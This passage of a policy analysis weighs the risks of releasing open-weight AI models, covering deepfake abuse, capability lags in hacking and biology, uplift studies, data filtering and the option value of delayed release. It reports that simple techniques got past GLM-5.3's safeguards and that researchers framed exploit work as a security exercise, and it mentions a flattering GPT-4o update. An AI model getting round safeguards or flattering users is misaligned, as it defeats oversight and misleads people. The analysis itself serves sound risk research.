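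Other figures can overstate the harm from open models. The American clearing house for reports of child exploitation received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. Kamachee and colleagues point out that these include grooming guides and "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, as well as generated abuse images. The reports also cover closed models, so much of the increase may have nothing to do with open weights.

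Databases built from news stories have a similar weakness. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, correctly notes that the prototype, PromptLock, had caused no actual harm. But a researcher who counted entries without reading them could count it as an attack.

Journalists and security companies can also blame AI without proof, because a well-written phishing email looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Investigators could identify the models in PromptLock and LameHug because the programs contained instructions for contacting them, but most fraud leaves no such clue. Companies that run closed models can search their own records for criminals and publish what they find, as Anthropic did with the ransomware developer. A tally of known cybercrime cases will therefore tend to overstate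 the share that involves closed models.

Surveys can reach victims whose images never appear on any site that researchers monitor. IWF cites a study by UNICEF, Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT, in which at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries disclosed that someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes within the past year. But a child is unlikely to know which model the abuser used, so we can't tell from the study how many of these cases involved open weights.

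### Remedies aimed at distribution and use

Since nobody can recall an open model, most remedies target the websites that share altered versions, the apps built on them and the images themselves. In May 2025 Civitai committed to removing all deepfakes of identifiable people, which the Oxford Internet Institute (2025) welcomed. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites 404 Media's reporting that users responded by copying more than 5,000 of the deepfake models to Hugging Face. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that sharing of such tools on 4chan rose briefly that July and August, possibly because people had moved there from Civitai.

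The removal may still have helped. Hawkins and colleagues had counted more than 34,000 celebrity variants on Civitai, compared with the 5,000 that reappeared on Hugging Face, although others may have resurfaced elsewhere. Casual users could no longer find the variants with a simple search, even though determined users could keep copies. Kamachee and colleagues argue that this kind of friction reduces harm even when it can't prevent all of it.

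The evidence on closing websites is less encouraging. MrDeepFakes shut down in May 2025, the same month the United States adopted the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined three other sites that carried such images. It used statistical models of each site's activity before May to predict what would have happened without the law and the closure, then compared the predictions with what users actually posted. Sharing did not decline, and some activity appeared to have moved from MrDeepFakes to these sites.

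Because the law and the closure coincided, the study can't separate their effects. It was also too early to judge the whole law, since platforms did not have to remove reported images within 48 hours until May 2026. The results do suggest that closing one site, even the most prominent, does little while others remain open. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* therefore maps the whole chain of services behind these images, including the payment companies that let people profit from them and could refuse to serve the trade.

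Some governments now also act against the tools. In March 2026, the IWF reported that a British bill close to becoming law would make it a crime to make, possess or supply an AI tool for generating child abuse images. American federal law had no explicit offence of this kind, although 45 states had criminalised AI-generated or computer-edited abuse material itself. A ban on possessing such tools can cover a fine-tuned model on someone's computer, but the police still have to find it.

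The European Union's ban on nudify apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). An amendment that took effect in July added the ban to the EU's AI Act, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

There is a good case for banning the apps rather than the models they use. The IWF sees no positive use for an app that undresses people in photographs, whereas general image models have many legitimate uses. A ban could help many victims, because the apps serve people who lack the skill to run a model themselves. But it will be much harder to enforce against someone who makes the images at home with a downloaded model, as many of the people on 4chan appear to do.

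## Which misuse can be foreseen from what closed models already do?

The fake images, scams and propaganda documented so far need only abilities that open models already have. We can foresee what comes next by looking at closed models, because open models usually match them within a year. The capability lag is the time between a closed model showing an ability and an open-weight model matching it. If a test finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, we can add the lag to the date the closed model first showed it to estimate roughly when anyone will be able to download that ability. With a lag of six months, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model in January should appear in an open one around July.

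Governments and developers can use such a forecast to prepare before a first attack. But the forecast only predicts when the ability will arrive. Whether anyone uses that ability to cause harm depends on who wants to, what else they need and how well their targets have prepared.

### How long is the lag?

Estimates from the second half of 2026 mostly put open models three to seven months behind closed ones. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a range of four to seven months, based on two kinds of test. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to ones that usually require ten years of security experience, and it held at every level of difficulty. The upper figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, and AISI trusts it less because it has only a few such simulations. It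 is also unclear whether a model that gets stuck halfway through one lacks hacking skill or is just bad at following a long plan.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on a combined index of hacking ability. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. That estimate uses scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which cover many abilities besides hacking.

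*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model was less far behind closed models in hacking than in general ability, the opposite of what the figures above might suggest. Its hacking matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, while its overall abilities resembled those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

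Results also vary between tests of the same subject. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a public test of finding known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. On that test alone, it hardly lagged behind closed models.

Public benchmarks probably overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?* reports that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can train their models to do well on tests they can see. However, the private figure may be too high, because people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models so that their questions stay secret, and faulty hosting can make a model perform worse than it should.

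The measured lag also depends on which day and which closed models are compared. Raschka's figure describes a single day, about a month after a strong open model came out. The software developer Simon Willison reported that when Moonshot announced that model, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. An average over several months includes periods when open developers have nothing new to offer. For general ability in the first months of 2026, the research group Epoch AI calculated an average lag of four months. Raschka also counted only closed models that the public could use, so the true lag would be longer if a company had a stronger model it hadn't released.

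| Estimate | Open model | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | About 3 months |

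For hacking, four to seven months is a reasonable range to plan with. Defenders should prepare for four months, since being ready three months early harms them much less than being three months late.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

We can test the method on a case from 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software.

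Adding AISI's four to seven months to 7 April gives a window from early August to early November. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks, so an open model with this kind of ability arrived in late August, less than five months after Mythos Preview.

The forecast was not obvious at the time. AISI had warned in July that its measurements did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. That same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a reason to expect that open models would take longer to do so. Testers asked models to build exploits for 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. The most serious exploits let an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The best closed models built such exploits for 20 of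 the flaws on average, and Kimi K3, then the newest leading open model, built none.

GLM-5.3 appeared three weeks later. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's own description of the model, reports that its scores on exploit-building tests more than doubled. It attributes all of the gains over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same underlying model, so the improvement didn't require a new and larger one. Z.ai calls this an "emergent" ability that developed faster than it expected. "Emergent" is a slightly odd description, since Axios reports that the company deliberately let the model practise hacking tasks.

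GLM-5.3 may still be weaker than Mythos Preview, even though Fasano and colleagues write that both are strong at building complete exploits. Barry's estimate implies that GLM-5.3 matches the closed models of six to seven months before August, which means those of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. An open model can therefore gain a dangerous ability before it does everything as well as the closed model that had it first.

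Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, so we should treat its claims about a rival with some care. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. However, independent evidence supports the claim that GLM-5.3 can build exploits. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI on the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes the code of Firefox's security fixes before the repaired browser reaches users, and that code can reveal what is wrong with the version people still have. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to build working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October.

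Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Ament and colleagues had spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work overall, much of it on building a realistic test environment. They spent about the same amount on Chrome without success. They told the model that the task was a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked them. This was a controlled test, but it shows that a downloadable model can now do work that used to need an expert or a restricted closed model.

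### A worst-case test in biology

Biology has fewer dated comparisons. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks in either field. If open models lag by roughly as much in biology as in hacking, the closed models of early 2026 give a fair idea of what people could download by the autumn.

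A developer can also test its own model before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss. Ordinary safety tests examine a model as the developer intends to publish it, but an attacker can fine-tune an open model. OpenAI's researchers therefore trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

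For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a task repeatedly, and training strengthens the behavior that earns good scores. The model could browse the web while it worked. For hacking, they trained it in a similar way on "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

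Wallace and colleagues then compared the altered model with others. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" level of danger in both fields. In biology, "High" means roughly that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. They concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but did not substantially advance them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

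*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) highlights a test of practical laboratory know-how on which gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. The leading open and closed models of the time scored within five points of a human expert's estimated score. A model can therefore pass an overall threshold while nearly matching a more capable model on a skill that matters.

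This was still a much better test than examining the original model and assuming that its refusals would hold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the attack used the company's own training technology, which few criminals could match. But attackers have unlimited time after a release and can use methods invented after the developer's tests.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would be more dangerous than the open models already available. On most of the biology tests, it found another open model that scored about as well as gpt-oss. NTIA recommends this demanding baseline, but it works badly when every developer relies on it in turn. Ten releases could each add only a little risk over the one before and together take open models from harmless to dangerous, without any developer finding a substantial increase.

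The reassuring result for gpt-oss is also out of date. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and in CAISI's comparison GLM-5.2 performed as well overall as a closed model released eight months after o3. A developer releasing a model today would have to run the test again.

### What beginners can do with a model's help

A model's score is weak evidence of what a person could achieve with it. Two studies from February 2026 directly measured what people could achieve with models, and their results were very different.

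*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured how much language models help beginners with biology work done at a computer. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered biology questions over two months. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program but knew little biology, did longer tasks that involved writing code. Participants with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The researchers had scores from experts using the internet for four of the tests, and beginners with models beat the experts on three of them.

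The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so the beginners weren't getting the models' best results. About nine in ten participants also reported little difficulty getting risky information despite the models' safeguards. If people can easily get such information from closed models, publishing a model without safeguards adds less risk than it would otherwise.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment that randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with language models or with only the internet. Their tasks together resembled the work needed to produce a virus. Earlier studies of this kind had involved ten people or fewer. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, which stopped them from choosing a favorable measure afterwards.

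Four participants with a model (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) of those without one, a difference that is not statistically significant. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for instance, 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so a model could hinder slightly or help a lot.

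The two studies are compatible, because a model can explain a procedure very well to someone who still contaminates the samples. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. The laboratory study supports the view that this remains a barrier for beginners. But it gives no reason to think that information is useless, and so few people finished that the study could not have detected a modest effect on completion.

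The laboratory study also tested models from mid-2025, and open models have since passed that level. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform biologists with doctorates at writing laboratory procedures and at working out why an experiment failed, a skill that struggling beginners lack. We won't know how much of the barrier remains until somebody repeats the study with current models.

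Skilled and well-resourced attackers are also a concern. Zhang argues that before developers test a model, they should state which attacker they have in mind, including the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. A trained biologist with a laboratory and two years could get much more from the same model than a novice could in one summer. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

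### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that open models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. This figure is an average over possible outcomes, with no deaths in most years and millions in a very few.

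Greenblatt's reasoning starts from Covid-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thinks that such open models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like it by "somewhat more than 0.1%". We can check this by multiplying the added chance by the number of deaths:

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year

That is less than a third of his total of 100,000. To reach that total with pandemics the size of Covid-19, the added chance would have to be about 0.33 percent a year, or one extra pandemic every 300 years instead of every 1,000. "Somewhat more than 0.1%" would not normally mean a figure that high. Alternatively, if the added chance were 0.1 percent, the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people.

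Greenblatt probably means the second possibility, because he stresses that pandemics have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare, enormous events account for much of the average. For example, an extra 0.02 percent chance each year of a pandemic that kills 350 million people would supply the missing 70,000 deaths a year. But most of the estimate would then come from an event expected once in 5,000 years, and he doesn't say how likely he thinks such an event is. The figures he does give support 30,000 deaths a year.

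One commenter compared the estimate with history. Between 1900 and 2023, epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 0.0287 percent of the world's population a year, equal to about 2.4 million people in 2025, so Greenblatt's figure would add roughly 4 percent to that average. Terrorists caused almost none of those deaths, so although the comparison makes the estimate sound modest, it isn't evidence about the risk they pose.

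Greenblatt admits that the estimate depends heavily on how many people are both willing to attempt an attack and at least slightly competent, which nobody knows. A famous early attack could raise that number by inspiring others, as mass shootings do. He writes that relevant experts had reached similar estimates but had not published the models behind them.

Greenblatt's estimate also compares a world with these open models to one in which closed models have good safeguards against helping with biological weapons. If closed models give the same help, releasing the weights adds fewer deaths than he estimates. The estimate applies only to models that can help amateurs. In 2025 Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35 percent chance that o3 was one of them if someone used it as effectively as possible, and the laboratory study gives some reason to lower that figure for models of the time.

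A threefold error wouldn't change the practical conclusion much. Greenblatt values each life at between $1 million and $10 million, to include the wider economic damage of a pandemic, so 30,000 deaths would still cost $30 billion to $300 billion a year, enough to justify expensive precautions. A hundredfold error in the number of capable terrorists would matter much more, and the evidence doesn't rule one out. Greenblatt does not campaign against such releases, because he thinks open models do more good by reducing the risk of an AI takeover.

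### Removing the dangerous knowledge

When developers can identify a danger in advance, they can try to leave the relevant knowledge out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They searched the training text for terms associated with biological threats, then used a second program to judge whether the matching documents were actually about dangerous topics. They trained several models from scratch, some with the filtered-out documents and some without, and compared them.

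The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subjects than the unfiltered models and did as well on unrelated ones. They also withstood attacks of up to 10,000 rounds of fine-tuning, which used up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text about biological threats. Defences that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few dozen rounds.

However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody puts it in the prompt or lets the model search for it online. Filtering therefore does most to stop people who don't know what to look for. The models in the study had only 6.9 billion parameters, while GLM-5.3 has 320 billion. A larger model may be better at working out what its developers removed. This might be one reason filtering didn't help in the gpt-oss test that Casper and colleagues cite, but nobody has established that.

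Filtering training data probably suits biology better than hacking, because most people don't need a model that knows much about dangerous viruses, while a model has to understand how software fails to program well. GLM-5.3 improved at hacking through practice after its main training, so stricter filtering of the original text might not have prevented the improvement.

Greenblatt guesses that filtering virology data out of a model's training, or using unlearning to remove it afterward, might cut the risk of biological terrorism to a half or a third. That would be well worth doing, though the benefit lasts only until someone publishes an equally capable model without these safeguards.

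### Will the pattern hold?

Past lags are a weak guide to future ones. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell by two or three months between 2025 and 2026. Over roughly the same period, the lag in general ability may have grown slightly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

Governments could also lengthen the lag on purpose. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers stay within a few months of American ones partly through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. It wants the United States to stop industrial-scale distillation and enforce limits on chip sales. If these measures worked, the lag would grow. China's draft export controls could have a similar effect by keeping the best Chinese weights at home. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in slowing its rivals, and defenders who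 relied on a forecast of successful enforcement would be badly exposed if it failed.

Another objection is that few people can run the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Willison (2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary home computer has. This is a serious obstacle for a lone attacker who wants complete privacy.

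It is temporary, however. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. Attackers can also rent a large open model from a hosting company, though with less privacy. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models in its comparison. A hosting company could watch for misuse, but none of those that Ament and colleagues used stopped their work on Firefox.

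### Attackers and defenders

Defenders gain from these models too, and they usually get the best ones first. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The capability lag gave them a few months to repair those flaws before attackers could download a similar model. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its systems, according to Axios. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 found a flaw that Mozilla didn't know about, and Mozilla repaired it after the researchers reported it.

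The companies behind NVIDIA's letter argue that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Zhang doubts this for cybersecurity, at least in the short term, and cites an early poll in which experts leaned toward the same view. Attackers still need only one flaw, and AI tools are too unreliable for defenders to fully trust them inside the systems most likely to be attacked. Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side benefits more overall.

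Much will depend on how quickly fixes reach users. Finding a flaw helps defenders only if they fix it before attackers exploit it, and attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 took as little as 12 hours to build one of its attacks on Firefox. Firefox and Chrome now release weekly updates, which may still be too slow. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes secret until they are ready to install. Browser makers can do that, but hospitals and factories often run old software that nobody updates for years.

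The case for an attacker's advantage is stronger in biology. Anthropic worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in an emergency. The laboratory study suggests that models could not help beginners do this in 2025. If that changes, defenders will have no response as fast as a weekly software update.

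Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies, which can make a biological attack harder to prepare by checking both the order and the customer. Greenblatt thinks that much stricter checks could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, whether open or closed. He does not expect such checks to work against models that can help design new biological weapons.

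## Can a harm that nobody can yet describe count against a release?

Filtering virology out of training data works only if somebody has first identified virology as a danger. Developers can't filter out or test for a harm that nobody can describe yet. A developer who expects surprises can still delay the release, keeping the model on its own servers for a while and watching what people do with it. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much users lose without the weights and how much the developer could learn in the meantime.

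### Where the surprises come from

People keep finding ways to make a downloaded model more capable, sometimes without changing its weights. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as better prompts or fine-tuning it to use a web browser. They estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques matched the effect of more than a fivefold increase, and some matched more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

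A more recent case involves gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in 2025. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) kept training the model on a single problem while it tried to solve it. In each of 50 rounds, the model wrote 512 solutions, a computer scored them, and the training adjusted the model to favour whatever had produced the highest scores. This method is meant to find one excellent answer, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to do well on average.

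One task was to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The unaltered model made 25,600 attempts, and its best kernel took 5,390 microseconds on Nvidia's H100 chip. With the new method and the same number of attempts, the best kernel took 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the fastest human entry in a competition. A typical run cost about $500, so a small group could afford to use the method on weights that OpenAI could no longer recall.

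The gains were smaller elsewhere. On a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, the method improved the best known upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. But the unaltered model reached 0.380906 with the same number of attempts, so more than a third of the improvement came from repeated attempts alone. In another kernel competition, the method did not beat the best human.

The faster kernel shows that tests before a release can't establish a lasting upper limit on what people will get a model to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which studies how humans might lose control of AI, made this argument to the US government. It warned that wide experimentation might unlock abilities the developer never saw, and that tests cover only a tiny fraction of what models may be able to do. The kernel is not an example of a harm that nobody could describe, because faster code is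 harmless and writing it was already a familiar ability. The method also needs problems for which a computer can score each attempt.

People can also merge several fine-tuned versions of a model by averaging their weights, which may produce a mixture of abilities that no developer tested. Casper and colleagues note that methods for tracing a model's ancestry mostly assume a single parent, so investigators may struggle to work out what went into a merged model.

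Other surprises come from users rather than from the model's abilities. In NTIA's example, a foreign agent might use deepfakes to disrupt an election, but the problem grows when schoolchildren everywhere can make fake videos of their classmates. A tester could measure how realistic the videos are without foreseeing who would make them. NTIA says technical testing "cannot anticipate the many ways that a model might be used".

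NTIA expected openness to increase both benefits and risks, because when more people experiment with a model, they find more new uses for it, both beneficial and harmful. People may disagree about which uses are harmful, and NTIA thought models were changing too quickly for anyone to judge the overall balance of benefits and risks.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a model's risks can also change significantly even if its abilities don't. A hospital might connect an old model to a new system, for example, or a government might stop funding a defence that had kept some misuse in check. Other changes in society can make a model safer. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, expect that some models too risky to publish at first may become safe as society's defences improve.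 If so, the developer has a reason to delay the release rather than rule it out.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists studied a similar problem in the 1970s, when they asked how governments should decide whether to develop wild land. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. The government can delay the road and still build it later, but it can't restore an old forest after cutting it down. If research might soon show that the forest is more valuable than anyone thought, the government has a reason to wait.

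Arrow and Fisher (1974) analysed the same kind of decision in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Economists now use "option value", or "quasi-option value", to mean the benefit of keeping a choice open while learning more. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains that this value arises only when the future is uncertain, the action is irreversible and the decision-maker can learn something by waiting.

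We can write option value as a difference between two averages. Let A and B be the uncertain future results of two choices, such as preserving the forest and building the road:

option value = average of max(A, B) − max(average of A, average of B)

The first term is what a person can expect if they learn the results before choosing, and the second is what they can expect if they must choose now. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns the results can always ignore them and choose as they would have anyway. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) adds that the difference doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even someone who cares only about the average outcome should count it.

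### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model will be useful for two years. Publishing the weights brings society 10 units of benefit per year. Hosting the model brings only 7, because some users need to alter it or run it privately. With probability p, someone discovers a harmful use that would do H units of damage in the second year. A developer who hosts the model learns of the danger in time and withdraws the model, which avoids the damage but gives up that year's 7 units. If the developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw them, so the damage occurs.

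The expected values are:

Release: 10 + 10 − pH = 20 − pH

Hosting: 7 + 7(1 − p) = 14 − 7p

Release is better only if pH is less than 6 + 7p. If p is 5 percent, the right-hand side is 6.35, so H must be below 127. A 5 percent chance of a harm about 13 times the model's yearly benefit would therefore make hosting the better choice.

A developer that ignored its ability to learn would decide at the start whether to host for both periods, worth 14 − pH, or stop after the first, worth 7. Release would seem better than either option for any H below 260, which is about twice the harm the developer would accept if it planned to respond to new information. Arrow, Fisher and Henry warned against this mistake, which analysts make when they replace an uncertain future with its average.

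The result also depends on how much benefit the hosted version brings. If hosting brought only 2 units per period, it would be worth 4 − 2p in total, and release would be better whenever pH was less than 16 + 2p. When p is 5 percent, the limit on H rises from 127 to 322.

| Chance of harm (p) | Limit on H if hosting is worth 7 per period | Limit on H if hosting is worth 2 per period |
|---|---|---|
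| 20% | 37 | 82 |
| 5% | 127 | 322 |
| 1% | 607 | 1,602 |
| 0.1% | 6,007 | 16,002 |

Developers can strengthen the case for delaying a release by making restricted access more useful. Casper and colleagues discuss split deployment, in which part of the model runs on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server, so the developer could still switch off its part. But splitting the model makes it slower, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small.

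### Would hosting reveal the danger?

The example assumes that the developer would notice the danger and withdraw the model. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier research that a series of decisions creates an option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later and a meaningful choice to make. OpenAI did withdraw its flattering update to GPT-4o, but it had an earlier version to offer instead. Withdrawing a product with no replacement would be harder for a company.

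Hosting may not keep the choice open for long, either. MIRI points out that the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked, and a leak is as irreversible as a release. Rivals' releases matter more, since open models now trail closed ones by months. If a rival publishes an equally capable model before the second period, the same harm may occur whatever the first developer does. The developer would then have given up some benefits without preventing any harm, unless the delay gave others time to prepare.

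Some lessons may come only from releasing the weights. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) distinguishes between information that arrives independently of a development and information that only the development can provide. Biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting it down, but an oil company may have to drill a well to learn whether there is any oil. When only development can provide the information, the need to learn strengthens the case for at least some development.

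Open models have elements of both. A developer can learn about unexpected uses by watching a hosted model, but not about what people would do with altered copies on private computers. The developer can narrow this gap by letting customers fine-tune the hosted model. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using such a service as a step towards release would usually not restrict the training data, in order to observe more realistic misuse.

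We can add this to the example. Suppose the developer hosts the model for one period and then publishes the weights unless it has discovered the danger. Let q be the chance that hosting would reveal a danger that exists. This staged release is worth 7 + 10(1 − pq) − p(1 − q)H, so publishing immediately is better only if:

H < 10 + 3/(pq)

With p at 5 percent, the limit on H is 70 if hosting always reveals the danger, 130 if it does so half the time, and 610 if one time in ten. If hosting reveals nothing, immediate release is always better, because the staged release runs the same risk and loses 3 units of benefit. The OECD likewise concludes, in general terms, that there is nothing to gain from waiting if it can't reduce our ignorance.

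Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, selected security partners tested the model first, other users then got hosted access, and the weights came last. The two-week delay was perhaps long enough to check for known hacking abilities, but it gave users little time to invent unexpected uses.

Lessons from a hosted model can also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models pauses in AI development generally, considers cases where safety knowledge loses value as AI improves. In one version, half of it survives each unit of progress. Researchers may then benefit from postponing some of their learning until stronger models can help them, although this leaves people less protected in the meantime.

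### Does the argument prove too much?

In a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, Arrow and Fisher say that an irreversible action may still be worth taking, and that irreversibility merely reduces the benefits to weigh against the costs. They anticipated the kind of objection a critic could raise here, that the reasoning above condemns every irreversible publication, even a chemistry textbook, which nobody can recall and whose author can't foresee everything readers will do with it. In the example, release remains the better choice whenever the expected harm is small enough.

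The case for waiting is strongest when a model is far more capable than anything people can already download and a hosted version would serve most users well. It is much weaker for a small model designed to work on phones without an internet connection, which would lose most of its value if people could use it only through a server. It is also much weaker for a model no better than last year's open ones, which gives people few new abilities to experiment with.

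Another objection is that by delaying a release, we also lose benefits that nobody can foresee. Early supporters of the web failed to predict both loneliness and many of the web's good uses. If good and bad surprises are equally likely and equally large, counting only the bad ones seems arbitrary.

The usual reply is that a developer can respond differently to good and bad surprises. A developer that hosts a closed model can still publish the weights if it discovers unexpected benefits, but once it has published them, it can't take them back if it discovers unexpected harms. This justifies some delay, but it doesn't show that delay is harmless. A patient who would have benefited from an open medical model this year may die before one is released. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy, where it may be impossible to recover money spent on prevention or to undo damage from warming.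 Some good uses may also emerge only when people can alter the weights freely, in which case a developer that keeps hosting the model will never discover them.

The most serious objection is that p and H, the chance and size of the harm, are unknown by definition. If we could estimate them, we would presumably know something about how the harm might happen. The formulas can't supply these numbers, so they don't prevent people from using made-up ones.

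We can sometimes learn about p from similar releases without knowing the mechanism, much as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing how each fire will start. But we can learn little about rare events from a short record. If 60 releases each had a 5 percent chance of causing a grave and unforeseen harm, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no such harm. If each had a 1 percent chance, we would more likely than not see none. Past releases are also an uncertain guide to a model with abilities that earlier models lacked.

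People disagree about how much harm AI has already caused. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) argue that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and further development had taught people a great deal. The second reason is good, but the first is hard to accept given how many people have already used AI to make sexual images of children.

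### Deciding without probabilities

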